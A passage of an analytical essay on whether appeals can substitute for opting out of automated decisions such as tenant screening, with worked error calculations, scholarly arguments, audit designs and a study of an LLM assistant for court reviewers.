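For opt-outs to prevent as many errors as appeals correct, the humans have to be much better than the software if few people opt out, but only slightly better if everyone does, because the appeal process corrects so few errors. With a stronger appeal process, in which half of the informed victims appealed and 280 errors were corrected, 2,000 opt-outs could not match appeals. They could prevent at most 200 errors, the number the system would have made among those people.

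The calculation assumes that the people who opt out are typical, but they may be people like Mary Louis, who have a poor credit history and excellent references. If the system would have wrongly rejected 30% of the 2,000, refusal does better as long as humans wrongly reject fewer than 27.2%. To choose well, people need to know what information the software uses and roughly how the human will decide, though they don't need to be experts. An applicant with a good credit score who fears that a leasing agent will react badly to her name or accent should probably stay with the software. Opting out because a human sounds fairer may worsen her chances.

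The calculation also assumes that an error corrected on appeal does no harm. If a quarter of the harm happens before the reversal, the 56 corrections are equivalent to preventing only 42 errors, and the break-even rate for humans rises from 7.2% to 7.9%.

Allowing refusal can lead to more wrong approvals. The system in the example also rightly rejects 9,000 people. If a fifth of them opt out and humans approve 5% of those, the landlord gets 90 tenants who won't pay, compared with 4 who win an appeal by mistake. Humans might also catch some bad payers whom the software would have approved, but the example includes no figure for those. Reviewing opt-outs also takes much longer. At twenty minutes a file, 3,800 opt-outs take nearly 1,270 hours, while 120 appeals take 40.

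California's rules require a landlord to offer only refusal or appeal, but one could offer both. If humans wrongly rejected 8% of the 2,000 applicants who opted out, refusal alone would prevent 40 errors, fewer than the 56 that appeals alone would correct. But if the other 8,000 appealed at the same rate as before, their appeals would correct about 45 more errors, for a total of 85.

Another possibility is for the system to pass a case to a human when its confidence is low, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes. Since human time is limited, the designer has to balance accuracy on the remaining cases against the number passed on. Such a system helps people who would never opt out or appeal. It wouldn't have helped Louis if confidence depended on distance from the cut-off. Her score was far below it, so the system would have assigned high confidence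 to a decision that, by her account, was wrong.

### Is a human decision worth having as a right?

Huq thinks people should not have a general right to a human decision, though he accepts that machines shouldn't decide moral questions or predict things for which there are no good data. He is writing about decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those about bail and welfare. He argues that, because humans design and train every system, such a right makes sense only if it requires human judgment at a particular time, after the machine has classified somebody. His objections therefore apply to appeals at least as much as to refusal.

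He first argues that machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can do, so adding a human may add mistakes. He cites override studies like those discussed above, and also American federal sentencing. Judges had to follow numerical guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

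Huq also considers a case that seems to strongly support human review. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil told, failed an automated background check and was refused federal housing assistance. Then "one conscientious human being" looked into the result and found the system had flagged her in error. Huq asks the reader to also imagine an Elizabeth Taylor, whom the system has rightly refused and who appeals anyway. The reviewer can't easily tell the two apart, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. If Elizabeth wins, the benefit may go to her instead of someone who needs it.

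His further argument, that a human often has nothing to add when the law lists exactly which facts matter, is less convincing. Catherine Taylor objected to the system's wrong facts about her, not to the list, and a reviewer could correct those facts even under the strictest rule.

Huq instead wants a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, from a system that uses sound data and meets standards of privacy and equality. He develops the idea in the Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, which proposes that regulators enforce the right through mandatory audits. His example is the British exam grades that an algorithm predicted in 2020. If the predictions favoured wealthy schools, their students would keep the inflated grades, and wealthy students with low predictions would be the most likely to appeal. Individual appeals could make the results more unequal even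 if each reviewer acted in good faith.

An audit would be better at finding that kind of bias. It might not help Catherine Taylor, though, because a system can meet every standard on average and still confuse her with someone else. Much of the disagreement with Huq is about whether she has a claim to a correct decision in her own case, or only to fair treatment by a system with a low error rate.

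*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) takes the first view, arguing that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights based on a utilitarian calculation that they will be better off. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) attack the premise that human judgment is so flawed that a machine must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. These replies are strongest where a decision requires mercy or blame and weaker for a prediction about rent, since Huq could say that such a prediction involves little of either until someone chooses the cut-off.

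Some people value a hearing even if it won't change the result. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* treats correcting errors and respecting a person's dignity as separate benefits of being able to contest a decision. Huq replies that a rushed official who airs someone's failings in public may be more humiliating than a machine. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day demand machine decisions, particularly where human officials are perfunctory or take years. That is plausible for a routine benefits claim, but it supports giving people a choice, since anyone who prefers the machine need not opt out.

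Even the choice to refuse may become hard to define. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision, a right to opt out and a rule that excludes machines altogether, and warns that deciders who combine human and AI work will blur the line. If an applicant opts out but the leasing agent asks a chatbot to summarise her file and suggest an answer, AI still helps assess her application.

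### Appeals, audits and false comfort

Kaminski and Urban think that people need a right to contest AI decisions in addition to regulation of the system as a whole. They place this right in the American tradition of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and argue that it can be adapted to private companies that make many decisions quickly. They describe four models, which differ in whether a contest follows precise rules or a flexible standard, and in whether the law prescribes only the procedure or also defines what the person is entitled to.

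The second difference matters a lot for appeals. A law that requires only a procedure might require a landlord to read Louis's references, while a law that also gives her a substantive right might require the landlord to accept sixteen years of paid rent as sufficient proof, whatever her credit score. The reviewer would then have much less room to defer to the software.

Huq's worry about who appeals also applies to this proposal, as does the low correction rate in the screening example. Kaminski and Urban can answer that they don't want to rely on contests alone. An audit could catch errors that affect people who never complain, and an appeal could catch a mistaken record that an audit of averages would miss. But they argue for adding appeals to other protections, which gives little support to a law that replaces an opt-out with an appeal.

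Green (2022) is more pessimistic about humans in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Of the 41 policies he collected from around the world, twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Twelve of those first twenty let people request human intervention after the decision. Green objects that this relies on people to act after they have been harmed, when many lack the means or knowledge to do so, and that the remedy can be slow.

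His larger objection is that human oversight makes bad systems look safe. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm to decide without a human to correct it should improve it or stop using it. Instead, they promise that a human will catch the errors, although the evidence suggests that humans do this badly. Agencies and vendors can then praise the algorithm when it works and blame the staff when it fails. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

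Green also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score at sentencing. The court defended the sentence partly by saying that the judge would have imposed it without the score, but a score can't improve sentencing if it never changes a sentence.

His remedy is to make an agency justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that any human oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan. This would protect people who never opt out or appeal. But it would be slow, and the public might approve a system that treats an unpopular group badly.

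The argument is limited as a case against appeals because most of the evidence comes from people who see a recommendation before deciding, whereas someone who appeals can bring facts that the system never had. Green also mentions a counterexample, the child maltreatment hotline workers who caught many of their tool's errors. He agrees with Huq that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but accepts the computer scientist Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context.

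An opt-out can also give false comfort. A company that offers one could tell people it wrongly rejects that they chose an automated decision, even if the opt-out was a link at the bottom of a form and the alternative took six weeks.

### What job seekers choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. They randomly varied who made the decision and the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). They also varied whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection and an independent check for bias. Because they varied each feature separately, they could estimate how much it changed people's choices.

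| Feature | Average change in the chance that people chose the system |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +0.257 |
| Wrong rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

The option to appeal made people 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, a slightly larger effect than that of an opt-out. Both mattered much less than having a human make the initial decision. An audit, Huq's preferred protection, mattered least.

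If people wanted appeals only to correct errors, they should have valued an appeal more when the system made more errors. A system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants gives an appeal three times as many errors to fix as one that wrongly rejects 10%. Yet neither the appeal nor the opt-out became detectably more valuable as errors rose. Before looking at the data, Wang and colleagues had decided to treat a change of up to 0.05 as negligible, and the changes for both features stayed within a stricter limit of 0.03.

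One explanation is that people value having a say for its own sake, which would count against Huq's suggestion that the demand for human review is little more than an aesthetic preference. Wang and colleagues mention that people may also doubt that an appeal works well at a company whose system makes so many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system's actual error rate is lower than stated. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

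The study gives lawmakers a reason not to assume that an accurate system makes procedure unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether an appeal is an adequate replacement for an opt-out. Its figures for the opt-out average over systems with and without an appeal, so they don't show whether someone who already has an appeal would still want to opt out. The participants weren't a representative sample, and they were choosing between imaginary systems in which no feature had a downside. Nobody told them how accurate the human alternative was, how long it took or how often appeals succeeded. A person could sensibly choose the opt-out without that information and regret it after learning that the human rejects qualified applicants more often than the software does.

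The break-even calculation also depends on how many people would use either right, which choices on a screen don't show. A feature described as "available" in an experiment may not exist in practice. Wang and colleagues point out that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but the rules don't require employers to provide one.

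## How could one test whether an appeal route is good enough?

A written policy, a named reviewer and a high overturn rate can't show how many errors an appeal route misses. The landlord in the screening example could produce all three, yet 944 of the 1,000 wrong rejections stood.

Of those 944 people, 920 never appealed, so they don't appear in the appeal records. Somebody has to open files that nobody complained about to find them. The other 24 appealed and lost, and finding them means checking the reviewer's answers against better ones.

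### Deciding unappealed cases again

The landlord in the example rejected 10,000 applicants, of whom 120 appealed. An auditor lists the other 9,880 rejections and draws 400 at random. If the auditor instead picked files that looked odd or had scores just below the minimum, the auditor would learn little about the rest.

The auditor then removes the score and the result from each file and mixes in some files of approved applicants, so the assessors can't assume that every file was a rejection. The auditor also asks the applicants for whatever they would have sent with an appeal, such as references, because assessors who saw only the file the software used would repeat the software's mistakes. Two assessors who had no part in the original decisions judge each file separately against a written standard, and a third settles their disagreements.

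Suppose they conclude that 37 of the 400 rejections were wrong, or 9.25%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual formula for a 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of wrong rejections in the sample and *n* is the number of files. The interval runs from about 6.4% to 12.1%. Across all 9,880 unappealed rejections, 9.25% implies about 914 uncorrected errors, and the interval implies between about 630 and 1,190.

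The assessors should also re-decide the 120 appeals, again without seeing the results. They would find the 56 errors that the reviewer corrected and the 24 that she wrongly upheld. Appeals corrected 56 of about 994 errors, a correction rate of 5.6%. Across the interval, the rate would range from 4.4% to 7.9%.

Even on the most favourable figure, more than nine in ten errors go uncorrected, so a larger sample wouldn't change the verdict. A sample of 100 files would be enough. If the assessors found the same share of errors in it, the correction rate would lie between 3.6% and 12.9%. At twenty minutes a file, two assessors who each read every file would need a combined 67 hours or so for 100 files, compared with 267 for 400.

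This assumes that the assessors are always right. Because correct rejections outnumber wrong ones by about ten to one, even a few false alarms distort the result. Suppose the assessors recognise 90% of the wrong rejections but also call 5% of the correct ones wrong. They would report about 52 errors in the sample instead of 37, which implies nearly 1,300 uncorrected errors. If the auditor knows how often the assessors make each kind of mistake, the distortion is easy to remove:

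true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

where *s* is the share of wrong rejections they recognise and *f* is the share of correct ones they call wrong. With a reported share of 12.9%, the formula gives back 9.3%.

A team in Los Angeles ran a similar audit of debt cases. When somebody sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a contest. Defendants respond in only 6% of the debt collection cases filed in the county's Superior Court, so almost nobody complains about a bad claim. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that law students examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. At least three students checked each case against legal requirements, and the researchers took the majority view.

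The researchers found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. In 10% of cases, a defect should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first. Humans had made these decisions under great pressure. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, whereas the students took fourteen. Among 92 cases drawn at random from requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked, though six had a defect that should have prevented judgment.

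### Who decides what counts as wrong?

The Los Angeles students could check most points against a statute, but tenancy decisions have no comparable list of criteria, so whoever writes the standard can change the result a great deal. Suppose that 12 of the 37 wrong rejections rest on a mistake in the file, while in the other 25 the file is accurate but omits strong evidence in the applicant's favor, as it did for Mary Louis. A landlord who counts only mistakes in the file would report an error rate of 3% and about 300 uncorrected errors instead of 914.

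In SNAP, the American food aid programme, the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Every month, state agencies review a random sample of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended. In fiscal year 2023, they found an error in 44.5% of these cases. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme, explains in *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* that this total includes late or unclear notices and missed procedural steps. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, which is the better figure for estimating how many families wrongly lost food aid. The notices were inaccurate in 18% of cases, which is more relevant to whether families could have understood the decision well enough to challenge it.

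Auditors should therefore publish a separate count for each kind of error, and define each kind before they open any files. Neither the landlord nor the company that sells the score should write the standard alone. A panel with a tenants' representative could write it, though its members might never agree on how many years of paid rent outweigh a bad credit score. In that case, the auditors can report the result under each side's standard.

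No panel can see whether rejected applicants would have paid the rent. The only direct way to find out is to accept some of them. A landlord could offer apartments to fifty rejected applicants chosen at random and watch who pays. That would cost money, but the applicants would be unlikely to object. A court would find it much harder to release randomly chosen defendants whom a judge wanted to detain.

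SNAP also shows that counting errors doesn't necessarily reduce them. The national error rate for denials and terminations was 23% in 2016. In 2024 it was 43.81%, and above 50% in 14 states, according to FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* lists rates of 82.3% for Georgia and 18.4% for Idaho. FRAC blames federal incentives, which penalise states for paying the wrong amount but don't reward them for letting eligible people in. The penalty will grow in October 2027, when states that misstate 6% or more of their payments must start bearing part of the cost of benefits, according to Chohlas-Wood's *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026). A family that a state wrongly turns away receives no payment, so it doesn't count toward the payment error rate.

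### Planting errors among the appeals

An organisation can also test its reviewers with cases to which it already knows the answer. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests "mystery shopping" in its draft guidance *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), where the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether its staff detect them.

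A lender that hears several thousand appeals a year could test its appeal route by inventing 100 applicants and writing an appeal for each. In 50 cases, the denial is wrong for a known reason. A debt might belong to someone with the same name, a typist might have dropped a digit from the applicant's income, or the file might be accurate but a new letter proves that the applicant has paid off the loan that lowered her credit score. In the other 50, the denial is right, so a reviewer who reverses every denial doesn't get full marks. The lender adds these cases to the ordinary queue over several months, with nothing to distinguish them from real ones.

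If the reviewers reverse 35 of the 50 wrong denials, they catch 70%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 83%. The breakdown by type is more useful than the total. For example, reviewers who catch nearly every mistaken identity but ignore the letters are checking records rather than weighing evidence, and the lender can change their instructions. The lender can also give the same planted cases to the assessors who re-decide unappealed files, to get the *s* and *f* needed for the audit. An agency could run the exercise before it adopts a system, which would produce some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to publish first.

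Planted cases contain only the errors that somebody thought of. If a tenant score wrongly penalises people who won their eviction cases, but nobody at the company regards that as a mistake, nobody will plant a case to test for it. Reviewers who know about the exercise may also work more carefully or more timidly. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm, so an organisation that punishes individuals for missed cases could damage the review it is trying to measure.

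The exercise also begins only when a case reaches the reviewer, and most wronged people drop out before then. To cover that earlier stage, testers could pose as applicants from the start and record whether the rejection notice arrived, whether it mentioned an appeal, and how many steps and days it took to reach a person.

### Showing some reviewers the score later

Reviewers may miss planted errors because they read files poorly or because they follow the score. To find out which, the lender can randomly divide its reviewers and their cases into two groups. One group sees the score on opening the file, as usual. The other records a provisional answer before seeing the score and making a final decision, a procedure called sequential unmasking.

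Different reversal rates would show that the order matters, but not which group is right, as in the study of bullet comparisons. Planting cases with known answers solves this problem. Suppose each group reviews 100 wrong denials and 100 correct ones. The group that sees the score first reverses 56 of the wrong denials, the other group reverses 70, and each mistakenly reverses 10 of the correct ones. Seeing the score first therefore led to 14 fewer corrections without preventing any mistaken reversals. This difference is just large enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the second group had instead reversed 25 of the correct denials, its members might just be more willing to reverse any denial, and the lender would have to decide how much harm a mistaken reversal does.

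If reviewers often abandon a correct provisional answer after they open the score, and seldom abandon a wrong one, the score is making their decisions worse.

The landlord in the screening example hears too few appeals for this. With 60 appeals in each group, a difference between reversal rates of 50% and 60% could easily be due to chance. But the landlord could give copies of the same closed files to both groups of reviewers, who needn't know that the cases are over. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes an even simpler test: have a reviewer decide several cases before the algorithm does, then compare the answers to see how often the two disagree when the reviewer thinks independently. If the reviewer almost never disagrees after seeing the algorithm's output, the organisation has reason to run the full comparison.

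### Checking the design

These tests take time, so an organisation may want to look for obvious faults first. The table lists the main design features of an appeal and the failures each one addresses.

| Feature | Failure it addresses | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | People can't tell whether the denial was wrong, so they don't appeal | Whether the notice names a fact or criterion that the applicant could dispute |
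| New evidence | The reviewer repeats the mistakes in the software's file | Whether reviewers read what applicants send, and ever reverse because of it |
| A fresh decision | The reviewer suspects an error but upholds the denial | How sure the instructions require a reviewer to be |
| Independence | The reviewer fears blame for overruling the system | Who sets the reviewer's targets, and whether that person chose the software |
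| Time per case | The reviewer confirms the score because reading takes too long | How the time allowed compares with the time a careful assessor needs |
| Suspension of the decision | The apartment, job or benefit is gone before the person wins | What happens to it between the denial and the result of the appeal |
| Search for similar cases | One person wins and the faulty rule stays in force | Who looks for others after a reversal, and how many they find |

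In the screening example, the last feature could correct the most errors. Suppose 15 of the 37 wrong rejections in the sample came from deducting points for eviction cases that the tenant won. If the same proportion holds across all the unappealed rejections, the rule wrongly excluded about 370 people. Once an appeal or audit reveals the rule, the landlord can search the database for everyone it affected and reconsider them. That would correct more than six times as many errors as the appeals did, and none of those people would have to complain. It wouldn't help applicants whose wrong rejections had no common cause.

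Reasons also matter, because people can't dispute a rule they have never heard of. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises an example that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, gave in a comment on Colorado's draft rules. An employer that says it considered "employment information" has told a rejected applicant nothing she can use. If it says she had four recorded months of relevant experience and needed twelve, she can check the record or argue that the employer left out a job that should count.

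### What regulators ask for

Thornhill filed the comment in October 2026, in response to an interim draft of the rules that will implement Colorado's review right. Besides specific reasons, Thornhill asks for timely access to the supporting information, reviewers with authority to change the decision, and protection against avoidable harm while the review is pending. Organisations would also have to record what a human reviewer considered, at the time of the review. This would make it easier to enforce Colorado's ban on defaulting to the system's output. A log can show whether a reviewer opened the references, but not whether they thought about them. Thornhill presents several of these safeguards as proposals that go beyond the statute, and Contestability doesn't suggest that the state has adopted them.

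The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes in more detail the working conditions reviewers need. They should be able to consider facts that the algorithm doesn't use, understand roughly how it reaches its results, have enough time for each case and be able to reject its output without fear. The regulator cites Polish job centres, where staff rarely went against the system because they feared punishment. Their handbook told them that it recorded every change they made. In another example, a manager has formal authority to overrule the system and sees at once that a performance warning belongs to a different employee, but can't correct it because nobody has taught them how.

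The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation, and that number can support little more. It published its final guidance in July 2025, and its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) stresses that human intervention must be more than symbolic. The guidance mainly concerns humans who act before a decision takes effect, although the draft says that the same points are relevant to review afterwards. The regulator's fine on Uber suggests that a company that satisfied these points only on appeal might still break the law.

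The quality of an appeal matters more in Britain, where appeal is now the normal protection. In March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on what organisations must tell people about a decision, how people can make representations and contest the result, and what counts as human intervention. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice. In its impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The final version of the guidance had still not appeared in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

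Most of these criteria concern how reviewers work rather than how many errors they correct. An organisation could meet nearly all of them with an excellent reviewer even if very few wrongly denied people ever reached that reviewer. To measure the errors that appeals miss, a regulator could require large organisations to re-decide a random sample of unappealed denials each year and publish the results, as SNAP already does for food aid.

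### Should an AI help the reviewer?

The Los Angeles court can't give every debt case fourteen minutes of careful review, so Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that uses a language model to check the files. For each legal requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the file. It then recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied, with links to the evidence.

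The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of twelve cases. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it. Students with the assistant also worked about a quarter faster and made 62% fewer errors when judging whether the evidence supported the amount of the debt.

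Much of the improvement came from fewer false objections to valid claims. The assistant helped less consistently with finding real defects. Students who had it caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the company asked for too much, compared with 11 for the others, but each group caught only half of the six cases with a gap in the debt's chain of ownership. With so few defects, one or two cases can change these figures noticeably.

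The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, which is another example of automation bias. The assistant's correct advice more than made up for this. Worledge and colleagues caution that the students used it for only a few hours, and people may check it less carefully after months of use. The unaided students also had a checklist and far more time than court staff, so the benefit in a real court could be larger or smaller. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court. Their assistant used GPT-4.1, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

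Whether such help makes a reviewer more independent depends on where the assistant gets its information. The Los Angeles assistant, which the debt buyers didn't build, checks a company's claim against the company's own documents and gives a hurried attorney grounds to say no. A landlord's reviewer might instead get an assistant that uses the same credit data as the score and comes from the firm that supplied it. In the screening example, the reviewer wrongly upholds 24 denials. If an assistant with different blind spots from the scoring software flagged 70% of these, that would be about 17. If it shared the software's blind spots and flagged only 10%, that would be about two, and the reviewer would feel surer about the other 22.

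An independent assistant still can't check information that is missing from the file. In simulations of food aid reviews, Chohlas-Wood assumes that an AI could detect wages that a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never disclosed. An assistant can compare Louis's eviction record with her application, but it can't assess references that nobody asked her to send. The reviewer could use the time the assistant saves to ask for those references.

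The Los Angeles assistant displays its recommendation before the student answers, so it could influence a reviewer in the same way as the original score. The assistant could instead show the quotations first and hold back the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an answer. The experiment compared only students with the full assistant and students with none, so it can't show how much of the benefit would remain after this change. A third group that saw only the quotations would show that.
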